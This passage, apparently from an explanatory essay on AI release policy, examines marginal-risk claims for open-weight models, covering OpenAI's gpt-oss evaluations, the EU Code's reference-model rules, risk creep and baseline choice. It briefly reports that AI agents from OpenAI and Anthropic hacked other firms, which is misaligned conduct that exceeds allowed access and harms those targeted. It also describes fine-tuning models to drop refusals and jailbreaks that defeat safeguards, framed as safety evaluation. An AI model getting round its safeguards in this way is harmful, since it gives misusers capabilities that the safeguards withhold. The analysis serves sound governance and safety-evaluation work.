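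### Fine-tuning one side only

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but none of the other open-weight models, because it lacked the capacity to fine-tune them all. In the main biology tests, it also gave web browsing to gpt-oss and o3 but not to the three other open-weight models.

If OpenAI had never published gpt-oss, an attacker with millions of dollars to spend could have fine-tuned Kimi K2 or DeepSeek R1-0528 instead. At least for that attacker, the baseline should therefore include fine-tuned versions of those models. OpenAI acknowledges that it underestimated what they could do, which makes gpt-oss look relatively riskier than it was.

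The fully fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher than a version that had merely stopped refusing, by 8.7 points on Tacit Knowledge, 9.0 on Gryphon, 5.7 on ProtocolQA and 2.0 on TroubleshootingBench. As a rough estimate, the same gains would have put the best open comparator ahead of gpt-oss on the first three tests but left it about five points behind on TroubleshootingBench. Models respond differently to training, so the comparator's real gains could have been larger or smaller.

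A more even comparison also supports the TroubleshootingBench lead. The released gpt-oss, with no malicious fine-tuning, scored 23.0%, significantly better than all three open models, the best of which scored 18.4%, so one-sided fine-tuning cannot explain that gap. On the other tests, OpenAI found that at least one open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

OpenAI argues that most differences in setup favoured its own model, so when another model did better, that model was probably more capable. This is reasonable, and it makes the ties more reassuring than they look. It also makes the size of a lead hard to interpret.

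OpenAI may also have failed to bring out gpt-oss's full capabilities. It lists small and incomplete training data, fairly simple tools and no additional pre-training as reasons a real attacker might do better. These limitations are serious problems for the claim that gpt-oss stayed below High, but they matter less for marginal risk if the same improvements would help the comparators just as much.

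### Two models that arrived late

At first, OpenAI's main open comparator was DeepSeek R1-0528. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking after they came out partway through the process. According to the model card, the finding that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art was due in large part to these two models.

Their arrival changed little in the four internal tests, though, except on Tacit Knowledge, where Kimi K2 cut gpt-oss's lead from 7.0 points to 1.1. DeepSeek's model was already ahead of gpt-oss on Gryphon and remained the best open comparator on ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. Whether a model only weeks old should count at all is a separate dispute.

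The newer models came out too late to be included in the tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks. These tests covered knowledge of pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and rare specialist expertise. On average, fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

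SecureBio also ran a wider assessment that included design tasks and manual attempts to draw out harmful answers. It found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528 without fine-tuning, but fell short of o3 in reliability and depth. OpenAI cautions that the browsing setup for DeepSeek's model introduced some uncertainty. OpenAI later concluded from its own comparisons that Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss. The evidence that other open models had caught up therefore comes from OpenAI, since SecureBio examined only one other open model and found gpt-oss generally ahead of it.

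### No open comparator for hacking

For cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. It reasoned that one baseline was enough because even the most capable released models were still well below High in this domain.

Every version of gpt-oss scored at or below o3. On professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text, the version trained for hacking came within three percentage points of o3. Its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. None of the other methods OpenAI tried added more than four points. All the models scored zero on five simulated networks without hints.

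OpenAI thinks the training helped so little because gpt-oss already complied with the hacking tasks and made little use of browsing, whereas most of the gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding browsing. Most of the model's failures were general, such as managing time poorly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. OpenAI also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-resourced attacker could perhaps make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably expose them.

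These results are good evidence about absolute risk in 2025, but they cannot show how much gpt-oss added to the hacking abilities of open models. If the best downloadable alternative had been much weaker, gpt-oss could have been a large step for open models even though it was weaker than o3. Omitting the comparison with other open models probably did little harm at the time, because no model could get through the simulated networks unaided. A developer could not reasonably omit it now that GLM-5.3 is available for download.

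### What o3 without refusals stood for

In biology, OpenAI used a version of o3 that complies with harmful requests and was not available to the public. OpenAI meant it as an upper limit on what an attacker might extract from the ordinary o3 with jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

Using o3 without refusals is a cautious way to mark the High threshold, because refusals would hide some of its ability. But it is a lenient way to estimate the help that misusers already had, because it assumes that o3's safeguards stopped nobody. The more help the reference model is assumed to give, the less the new release appears to add, so an upper limit on that help produces a lower limit on marginal risk.

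Few developers could repeat this part of the study with a rival's closed model, because they have no access to a version without refusals.

One outside reviewer suggested that OpenAI measure the effect of refusals by counting a closed model's refusals as failures, then seeing how much the combined score rose when another model supplied the missing answers. A misuser might work this way, using a strong closed model for the harmless parts of a task and an open one for whatever the closed model refuses. OpenAI declined, saying that closed models already answered nearly all of its test questions, most of which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. The experiment would therefore have revealed little about real malicious requests. That is a fair reason not to run it on those tests, but it leaves open how much gpt-oss added for someone who already used closed models.

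### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. Among other things, it added training material on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose answers could not have leaked into the training data.

METR's (2025) review was narrow. OpenAI would consider only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. It removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but says its conclusions did not change.

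METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons behind them. METR also described o3 as close to High, because it had beaten expert baselines on three of four earlier biology evaluations, the exception being ProtocolQA. A model that scored below o3 could therefore still be close to High, and outsiders had no way to work out how close.

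The comparison with open-weight models does not have this problem, because anyone with enough hardware can download gpt-oss and its open comparators and test them side by side. However, TroubleshootingBench and some of the other questions were OpenAI's own.

Another gap is that METR was not asked to consider what would happen if someone with more resources than OpenAI's assumed attacker improved the model, for instance a biology start-up that retrained it extensively and then published the result. The same could happen with any open-weight comparator, but some models are easier to build on than others. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor, far less hardware than Inkling needs. OpenAI lists ease of fine-tuning and running among the factors its comparison left out, so two downloadable models with equal scores may not be equally useful to a misuser.

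### Comparisons in later releases

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools and proprietary models. They also warned that a comparison on release day does not establish how much harm may follow, since later fine-tuning can further weaken a model's protections.

Thinking Machines Lab argued that models comparable to Inkling or stronger in dangerous domains were already downloadable, and that defenders were already dealing with them. It did not consider this sufficient, so it also examined whether Inkling's image and audio capabilities, customisability or accessibility might make harmful capabilities easier to use. OpenAI had left out factors of this kind.

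Thinking Machines' comparison was broader than OpenAI's because it covered hacking as well as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and because outside testers at FAR.AI examined both areas. For loss of control, the company used a different reference. *Inkling-NVFP4*, the page for a compressed version of its Inkling model, describes a comparison that found Inkling materially weaker than "public frontier models".

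The worst-case testing appears to have been less demanding, however. Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Inkling to comply with harmful requests but does not describe any further training to strengthen dangerous skills. For gpt-oss, such training and browsing together raised scores on the biology tests by 2 to 9 points. Because Thinking Machines Lab did not name the open models behind its safety conclusion, outsiders cannot repeat the comparison as they could with gpt-oss.

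OpenAI has since fine-tuned gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models for safety classification. They come in the same two sizes as gpt-oss, according to heise online's *OpenAI Releases New Open-Weight Reasoning Model*. The parent model is an obvious reference for such a release, because misusers can already download it and fine-tune it themselves.

The gpt-oss study's comparison with a closed model would be harder to reuse. In 2025, scoring below o3 was reassuring because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High. By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three models in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it released them with corresponding safeguards. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, the level above High. An open-weight model could now score well below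 OpenAI's best closed model and still be too dangerous to release by the standard OpenAI applied to gpt-oss.

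## The view that the cited model must itself have acceptable risk

Some people think a developer may cite an existing model as the reference only if someone has assessed that model's own risk and found it acceptable. This requirement is meant to stop developers from using one careless release to justify another. The two views above, by contrast, accept a reference model without asking whether its developer should have released it.

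In the Heron example, Cedar is downloadable and just as capable as Heron, so Heron adds no successful attacks. People who think the cited model must itself have acceptable risk can accept this, but they object that nobody has shown it was safe to publish Cedar. If it wasn't, publishing Cedar was a mistake that Heron's developer should not treat as a standard.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue along these lines in *Beyond the Binary* that developers should open models on the basis of demonstrated safety rather than precedent. They point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. They concede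 that these benchmarks do not match Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so the comparison does not prove that R1 was equally dangerous. OpenAI soon used that version of R1 as its main open reference for gpt-oss. On this view, it would have had to show that R1's own risk was acceptable before citing it.

### The EU Code's conditions

The most detailed rule of this kind is in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which appeared on 10 July 2025.

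The Code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its safety chapter covers only models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has such risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

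The Code calls an acceptable reference a "safe reference model". A model can have this status for one risk, such as cyberattacks, and lack it for another. It must meet three conditions:

1. Its developer either placed it on the market before the Code's publication, or completed the Code's full risk assessment, found the risk acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules.
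2. The developer citing it has sufficient visibility into characteristics such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risk is unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk if it meets three more:

1. Its developer foresees no materially different way in which the harm could come about.
2. Its scores on relevant benchmarks are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" those of the reference. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
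3. No known difference between the models would foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and there is no other reason to think the new model is riskier.

The differences in the last condition include safeguards and "affordances", under which the Code also lists release and distribution strategies. A developer that hosts a model before publishing its weights therefore could not simply cite the hosted version as its reference model.

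Developers must also leave a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and what they do not know about the reference. If the reference later loses its status, they have six months to find another or complete the work they had skipped. By then, the developer of an open-weight model cannot undo the release.

### Whether a rival's open-weight model could qualify

A rival's model can formally qualify as the reference, and old models qualify most easily. DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 meets the first condition by date alone, even if nobody ever assessed its risk. This exemption fits poorly with the view that only assessed models should count, although the third condition still applies. The exemption also matters less every month, because few leading developers now want to publish a model that scores no higher than one from mid-2025.

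A newer model such as GLM-5.3 would need the full assessment and a report to the AI Office. The Code requires developers to publish only a summary of such reports, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risk. A company wanting to cite a rival's model might therefore have to ask the rival for proof. If the rival never followed the Code's process, its model does not qualify as a reference, even if it does well in tests run by others.

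Open-weight models offer more visibility than closed ones. The Code assumes that a developer has sufficient visibility into its own models and into any other model for which it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights. Downloading the weights provides only part of what is needed because, as Özcan and colleagues note, many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code. The developer could still try to show sufficient visibility through its own testing.

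The remaining condition could rule out GLM-5.3 as the reference model for cyberattack risk. Its hacking skills, together with Anthropic's finding that simple techniques defeat its safeguards, might well be reasonable grounds to doubt that its risk is acceptable. Neither would show whether it could be the reference model for biological risk.

OpenAI's biology results show how demanding the comparison itself would be. Fine-tuned gpt-oss beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by about 4 to 7 points on three of the four tests. To cite that model under these rules, OpenAI would have had to argue that these leads were minor and did not materially raise the risk.

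OpenAI could not have solved the problem by citing DeepSeek's model on one test and Kimi K2 on another, because the Code's comparison is with a single version of a single reference model. This rule is stricter than taking the best open-weight score on each test and easier to check, but it doesn't account for misusers' ability to switch between models.

### What a qualifying comparison excuses

Meeting all six conditions does not entitle a developer to publish. Under the Code, developers may go ahead only if they determine that the new model's own risks are acceptable, and they must explain in their report how the model and its reference meet the conditions. In return, the comparison excuses them from some further duties:

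- commissioning independent outside evaluations for the risk in question
- giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release
- updating the report every six months, if the model qualifies for every risk they identified
- publishing a summary of the report

The Code therefore uses a reference model much as Tse and colleagues use the closed frontier, to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. Under the Code, however, it also matters whether the reference model was safe.

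It drops that question for security against theft. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one" model whose weights anyone can download. Williams and colleagues read this clause as allowing comparison with open models. The downloadable model does not have to be a safe reference model, and its developer need not have assessed it.

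The looser rule makes sense for theft because a thief gains little from stealing a model when better weights are free, even if publishing those weights was unwise. The exemption does not extend to publication, which gives the model to everyone rather than to one thief. The exemption also requires the protected model to be weaker than the open one, so a model that only matches the best downloadable model would not qualify.

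### Enforcement since August 2026

The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission's evaluation unit has only 36 staff.

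*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other firms. Lawyers dispute how far the Act applies in such cases. These investigations concern the companies' own incidents, so they do little to clarify how the office would treat a disputed reference model.

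*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". A recall, the Commission's strongest power, can shut down a hosted service but not remove downloaded copies, so regulating open-weight models depends almost entirely on the assessment before release.

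### At least as safe as what already exists

European transport regulation has long used a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. This looks like a precedent for marginal-risk claims, since an operator can justify a new signalling system by showing that it is no worse than the current one.

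The principle works well on railways because the existing system is already quite safe. Van Gulijk (2024) describes a safety record that has improved significantly in recent years and a travelling public with very little tolerance for accidents. Being "no worse" than that record is a demanding standard. If trains crashed every week, the same principle would allow new trains that crashed just as often.

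A developer that cites GAMAB to support an open-weight release must therefore show that the existing models are an acceptable standard. It must also account for the fact that new railway equipment often replaces old equipment, while a new model joins those already in circulation. If an old signalling system and its replacement each cause one accident a year, the total stays at one a year, but a second AI model's accidents add to those caused by the first.

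### When the least careful developer sets the standard

Suppose five developers have equally capable models, and four of them decide that theirs are too dangerous to publish. The fifth publishes anyway. If any existing model can serve as a reference, the other four can then claim that releasing theirs would add almost no risk, so the fifth developer's careless decision overrides their earlier judgment.

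Williams and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They worry that one company could abandon a safety norm and that others would follow to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They describe this as a possibility rather than something that has already happened, and they note that companies also have a reason to keep such norms, since a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. They are writing about companies' competitor clauses, but the concern is more serious for open weights because publication is permanent.

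Requiring the cited model to have acceptable risk would stop the other four developers from citing the fifth developer's model, but it would not stop the fifth developer. The requirement's value depends on whether restraint by the other four limits the harm, influences later releases or gives governments time to act.

The problem gets worse if developers count models that they merely expect. Suppose two developers, North and South, each have a model as capable as Heron, and no other capable model is available. The table gives the number of successful attacks out of 100 attempts:

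| | South withholds | South publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **North withholds** | 4 | 20 |
| **North publishes** | 20 | 20 |

If North expects South to publish, it can calculate that its own release adds nothing, and South can do the same. Both then publish and together cause 16 additional successful attacks, although each had estimated its own contribution at zero. Koessler and colleagues warn of this situation, in which every company behaves recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Counting only models that are already public would prevent this particular mistake.

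### The asbestos example

Courts have faced a similar problem with harms that have several sufficient causes. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines over a career, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company could argue that its failure to protect the worker made no difference, because exposure at the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway. If a court accepted that argument from all five, no company would be held responsible.

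The companies are relying on the legal but-for test of whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. A marginal-risk claim applies much the same test before any harm has occurred. In some jurisdictions, courts set the test aside in cases like this and hold each company liable. Williams and colleagues do not offer a full legal analysis, but they think AI companies could face similar liability, especially if they recognised a risk, introduced safeguards and later weakened them because a competitor had done so.

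All five mines exposed the worker to asbestos, but an attacker who uses only Cedar gets no help from Heron. The analogy therefore fits better when several models contribute to the same harm, for instance by generating sexual images of the same person without consent. The analogy is also limited because liability determines who should pay after the harm has occurred. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions, so the case supports holding developers responsible more than it supports the claim that one developer's restraint prevents harm.

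### Limits that no comparison can lift

A stronger version of the view is that some models are too dangerous to publish, whatever else is available. On this version, even a carefully assessed reference model could not justify a release whose risk exceeds an absolute limit.

Other industries have limits of this kind. Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules cap the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing at one in a billion per flight-hour. For nuclear plants in the UK, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In many industries with two such limits, operators must reduce risks above the upper limit regardless of cost, and must reduce risks between the limits until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

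A similar scheme for open weights could allow comparisons with other models when a model's risk falls in the middle zone, but not when it exceeds the upper limit. It makes more sense to apply that limit to each model as though no comparable model existed. Heron would then account for 16 additional successful attacks, and a limit of 10 would rule it out even though Cedar is already available. If the limit applied to total harm in society instead, Cedar's release might already have exceeded it, and the rule would then forbid even harmless releases.

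Koessler and colleagues do not go this far. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they usually prefer limits on the increase in risk, and they leave open which AI systems belong in the baseline. Unreliable risk estimates are also a serious practical problem for absolute limits. Nobody can yet measure the risk from a language model the way engineers measure the failure rate of an aircraft part.

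Limits on capability are easier to apply. The Code requires developers to define measurable capability levels for each major risk and to include a safety margin, but it lets them choose the levels. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an absolute limit by checking whether an attacker could bring the model up to OpenAI's High threshold, and it assessed marginal risk separately. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may eventually be too capable for any form of open release to be safe.

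### Releases that would change nothing

The main reply is that if every attacker already has Cedar and Heron adds no risk beyond it, withholding Heron protects no one and deprives researchers and companies of a model they could study and adapt. The rule would also mostly restrain careful developers, since careless ones would ignore it.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they found little evidence about open-weight AI specifically. The benefit of a release is also marginal, in that it includes only what existing models don't already provide. If Cedar already gives attackers everything Heron would, it probably gives legitimate users much of what they want from Heron too.

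The reply is strongest when the new model helps lawful users much more than misusers. Suppose Cedar had a research-only licence and Heron had a permissive one. Companies that obey licences would gain a model they could use in their products, while criminals, who already ignored Cedar's licence, would gain nothing. Refusing to release Heron on the ground that nobody had assessed Cedar would be hard to defend if only the immediate effects counted.

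The reply assumes that the release would change nothing, but equal test scores do not establish this. Williams and colleagues point out that two models with different strengths may do more harm together than either could alone. A well-known developer's release may also reach people who had never heard of the earlier model.

The reply also treats each release separately. A developer that always publishes after a rival does gives other developers reason to expect that it will do so again, as in the case of North and South. If enough developers followed a policy of refusing to use unsafe models as references, the policy could prevent harm that no single refusal would prevent.

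Developers can also provide access without publishing the weights. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving vetted researchers access to high-risk models, as some biomedical databases do, or letting people experiment in controlled environments without downloading the weights. These arrangements cost money and exclude many users, but they preserve some of the benefits that, according to the reply, would be lost.

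## Release date: a fixed baseline or a moving one

Even a carefully assessed and freely downloadable reference model may be too recent to use as a baseline. With a moving baseline, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so developers can raise total risk substantially while each reports very little marginal risk. A fixed baseline is meant to show that cumulative increase.

Chen and Alaga (2025) call the fixed baseline "pre-AI" and the moving one "post-AI" in their workshop paper *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*). The pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023, though that still included some AI, since LLaMA 1's weights were already circulating. The post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available.

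Chen and Alaga reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the companies did not consistently specify which baseline they used. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives examples of different baselines in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). In mid-2025, Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline to assess a model before safeguards, while Microsoft and Meta compared their models with what was already available.

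The choice of baseline can determine how much marginal risk a developer reports. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts put one probability relevant to cyberattacks at 25% without a language model and 30–35% with the models of the time. The developer of another equally helpful model could report an increase of 5 to 10 percentage points against a baseline fixed before language models, or zero against a moving baseline that includes existing models. Either report would be honest, but a reader who saw only "low marginal risk" would not know which baseline the developer used.

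### How small increases add up

Suppose the chance of some serious harm is 0.10% a year, and a developer may publish a model if it raises this chance by no more than a tenth of its current level. Every developer uses the full allowance, and each release then becomes part of the baseline.

| Release | Yearly chance afterwards | Added by this release (percentage points) | Added since the start (percentage points) |
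|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.110% | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 4th | 0.146% | 0.013 | 0.046 |
| 8th | 0.214% | 0.019 | 0.114 |
| 12th | 0.314% | 0.029 | 0.214 |

After twelve releases the chance is 0.10% × 1.1¹², or about 0.31% a year, although no single release added more than 0.03 percentage points. At that annual rate, the chance of at least one such event in a decade would be about 3%, up from about 1%. Twelve releases would take a year at the pace of summer 2026, when a strong open-weight model came out every month.

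Some of this growth comes from expressing the allowance as a fraction of the existing risk. The twelfth developer is allowed to add almost three times as much risk as the first because the earlier releases have already raised it. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. An allowance of 0.01 percentage points per release would slow the growth, but twelve releases would still bring the chance to 0.22%.

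Test scores can creep upwards in the same way. If developers treat two models as comparable whenever their scores are within 3 points, twelve successive releases could raise the best open-weight score by 36 points without anyone reporting a meaningful difference. OpenAI's test for gpt-oss has the same weakness, because it asked whether the model would "substantially" advance the frontier without defining "substantially".

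The Frontier Model Forum calls this process "risk creep". In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) compare it to the "boiling frog", which does not notice the water slowly heating up. They worry that absolute risk could rise across all developers without anyone detecting it, and that companies make this more likely by using different baselines and measuring themselves against one another. They note that mature safety-critical industries mostly judge systems against predefined criteria and a stable baseline.

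Williams and colleagues use the same image for companies that gradually weaken their safeguards. They find this plausible, especially if no regulator or other body monitors the total.

These are arguments about what could happen, and the example assumes that every release adds risk. A model that only matches what people can already download may add none. Risk can also fall between releases as defenders fix flaws. But risk can accumulate without anyone behaving badly or miscalculating, which makes the accumulation harder to prevent than an openly reckless release.

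An exchange on the forum LessWrong shows how developers' marginal-risk estimates can add up to far less than the total risk. The post *marginal risk is bs* argues that with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. A commenter objects with the case of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the harm. The first brings the total to 80%, the second to 96% and the third to 99.2%, so the third adds 3.2 percentage points. The arithmetic is correct, but it also supports the post's complaint. If each developer includes the other two in its baseline, each reports 3.2 points, and the reports add up to 9.6 points when the actual risk is 99.2%.

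A fixed baseline corrects this only in some cases. If each of the twelve models in the table is stronger than the one before and makes it obsolete, comparing the twelfth model alone with the original world shows the whole increase of 0.21 points. But if the models are equally capable and each adds risk by reaching new people, the twelfth model alone would add about 0.01 points to the original world and look harmless. Measuring the accumulated risk would then require comparing the original world with one containing all twelve models.

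### The case against a fixed baseline

The world without a release includes every model that is already public. A comparison with 2023 therefore measures how much more dangerous a model is than that year's tools, which is not strictly its marginal risk. In the Heron example, a baseline with no capable model would make Heron's developer responsible for 16 successful attacks, although attackers could already carry them out with Cedar and keeping Heron private would prevent none of them.

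The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed standard could handicap a developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that companies may be unable to sustain one without industry-wide or international rules. The Forum represents companies that would face this disadvantage, so it has an interest in the argument. Still, the concern is serious for open weights. If only careful developers held to a fixed baseline, they would stop publishing strong models, and people who wanted one would get it from a less careful developer.

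The Forum also objects that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, if hospitals connect more equipment to the internet, ransomware gangs may do more damage whether or not they use language models. Anyone who simply compared this year's losses with those of 2023 would blame AI for the difference. Better defences, on the other hand, could hide a real contribution from AI.

A fixed baseline is also hard to test with people. Uplift studies compare people's performance on a task with and without AI. A fixed baseline requires a control group that works without AI, which is harder to arrange as AI becomes part of ordinary work and web search. People who have relied on assistants for years may also do worse without them than similar people did in 2022, which would exaggerate the uplift. Letting the control group use existing models is easier, but the study then measures uplift against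 a moving baseline.

### How SaferAI estimates a world without language models

Researchers at the organisation SaferAI avoid the need for test subjects. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the baseline from historical records and expert judgement. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each kind, they calculate:

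Expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers break each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and multiply the chances of completing each step. They then set a baseline by filling in every number for attackers who get no useful help from AI. Their sources include government agencies, law enforcement, security companies and case studies, and a cybersecurity expert reviews each baseline.

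They add AI only after that. They choose benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For most scenarios, they get these estimates from language models playing the role of experts instead. The calculation assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous capabilities, which suits open-weight models well.

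Suppose 50 gangs each make 4 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $1 million of damage per success. Expected damage without AI is then $10 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 60 gangs, 5 attempts and 7%, expected damage more than doubles to $21 million, although no single factor rose by more than 40%. A second, identical model might add nothing to the $21 million, but expected damage would still be $11 million above the AI-free baseline.

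In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models available during the research raised estimated risk above the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions because the method is new and uncertain.

The researchers also tested one expert reviewer by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities they sent, along with their supporting reasoning, and the expert challenged all three. This is encouraging evidence that a reviewer can catch planted errors, but it comes from one person and doesn't show that the other nine estimates were accurate.

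The baseline may not be entirely free of AI. Much of the data covers roughly the previous two or three years, which Murray and colleagues describe as a period before attackers widely adopted AI. They assume that any AI the attackers did have could not solve even the easiest benchmark task in the analysis. As support, they cite GPT-4o, which solved only five of the 40 Cybench hacking tasks (12.5%) in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved only two of the 40 BountyBench tasks (5%) in February 2025. If AI was already giving attackers some help, the baseline is a little too high and the estimated uplift a little too low. Newer data would increase this error, so anyone who wants to keep using the baseline has to preserve the old data.

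The method works best for cybercrime, which is common and leaves records. For biological weapons, the lack of recent attacks gives little more than an upper bound on the risk. For loss of control, there is no comparable baseline without AI to measure.

One clear advantage of a historical baseline is that it describes a world that existed and that people kept records of. Murray and colleagues point out that if their model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and yearly losses barely moved, analysts would have good reason to revise the model. Claims about a moving baseline can't be checked this way.

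### How recent a cited model may be

A developer that uses a moving baseline has to decide which models are current. None of the competitor clauses that Williams and colleagues reproduce sets a minimum age for the other model.

Misusers can already download an open-weight model released last week, so it belongs in a description of what is available to them. But nobody has had time to check its scores properly, find out how easily people can fine-tune it, or see what harm follows. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Google's 2025 framework allowed weaker security for a model whose capabilities resembled those of widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". A week-old model would meet that condition merely because there had been too little time for it to cause harm. The September 2025 wording that Williams and colleagues reproduce makes the comparison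 with publicly available models that have weaker security, and omits the condition about harm.

A sensible rule would let the developer include a week-old model in the baseline but also require it to report the result without that model. Readers can see such a result for part of the gpt-oss study, because two comparators arrived too late for some of the tests. If marginal risk is low only when the newest model is included, the developer can wait a month or two for better evidence. A short delay does little harm compared with a mistaken release, which nobody can undo.

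An announced but unreleased model should not count toward the baseline, because it gives misusers no help yet. Company policies have been looser. Anthropic's former clause extended to competitors that were only about to pass a threshold, and OpenAI's covers a competitor that might "develop or release" a dangerous system, so a model that exists only inside a company could qualify. By contrast, Chen and Alaga's post-AI baseline includes only models that are already available.

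The consequences of choosing the wrong baseline depend on whether the expected model arrives. Suppose 100 people attempt the attack every quarter, and Heron's developer releases it a month before Cedar is due. Heron then causes about 5 additional successful attacks if Cedar arrives on time, but 64 over the year if Cedar's developer cancels the release and no other capable model appears. A developer may forecast that its model's marginal risk will soon disappear, but it should present that forecast separately from its estimate for release day.

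Whether a superseded model stays in the baseline depends on whether it is open or closed. Downloaded weights keep working after a better version appears, so an old open-weight model stays in, though a stronger one will usually matter more. A closed model drops out when its operator retires it, so a developer that tested against one in spring and publishes in autumn has to check that the model is still available. Older models also have a longer track record, and a year without much visible misuse is better evidence than a week.

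The hardest case is a developer's own earlier release. Williams and colleagues list a company's previous model among the baselines in use, while Koessler and colleagues say it is unclear whether a baseline should include a company's own systems or only its competitors'. If the earlier weights are public, leaving them out would misdescribe what attackers have. But counting them without restriction lets a developer produce risk creep by itself.

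For example, suppose a developer publishes five models in a year, and each allows 2 more successful attacks per 100 attempts than the one before. Each release adds only 2 compared with its predecessor, but the developer's five releases together add 10 compared with the world before the series began. The developer should therefore include its earlier weights when describing what is already available, but add up the increases from all its releases when deciding whether the next one is acceptable. If the limit for the whole series were 5 additional attacks per 100 attempts, the developer would have to stop after the second model.

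This running total needs a starting point that the developer cannot keep moving. The most demanding choice is the world before the developer's first open-weight release. The date of its last full risk assessment would be more practical, provided that the assessment covered the total since the beginning, not just the latest increase.

### Reporting both baselines

Chen and Alaga recommend that developers clarify which baseline they use, be more transparent about risk factors, and prepare to reduce aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. Clarifying the baseline is the easiest of these. A developer could go further and report its results against both a fixed and a moving baseline.

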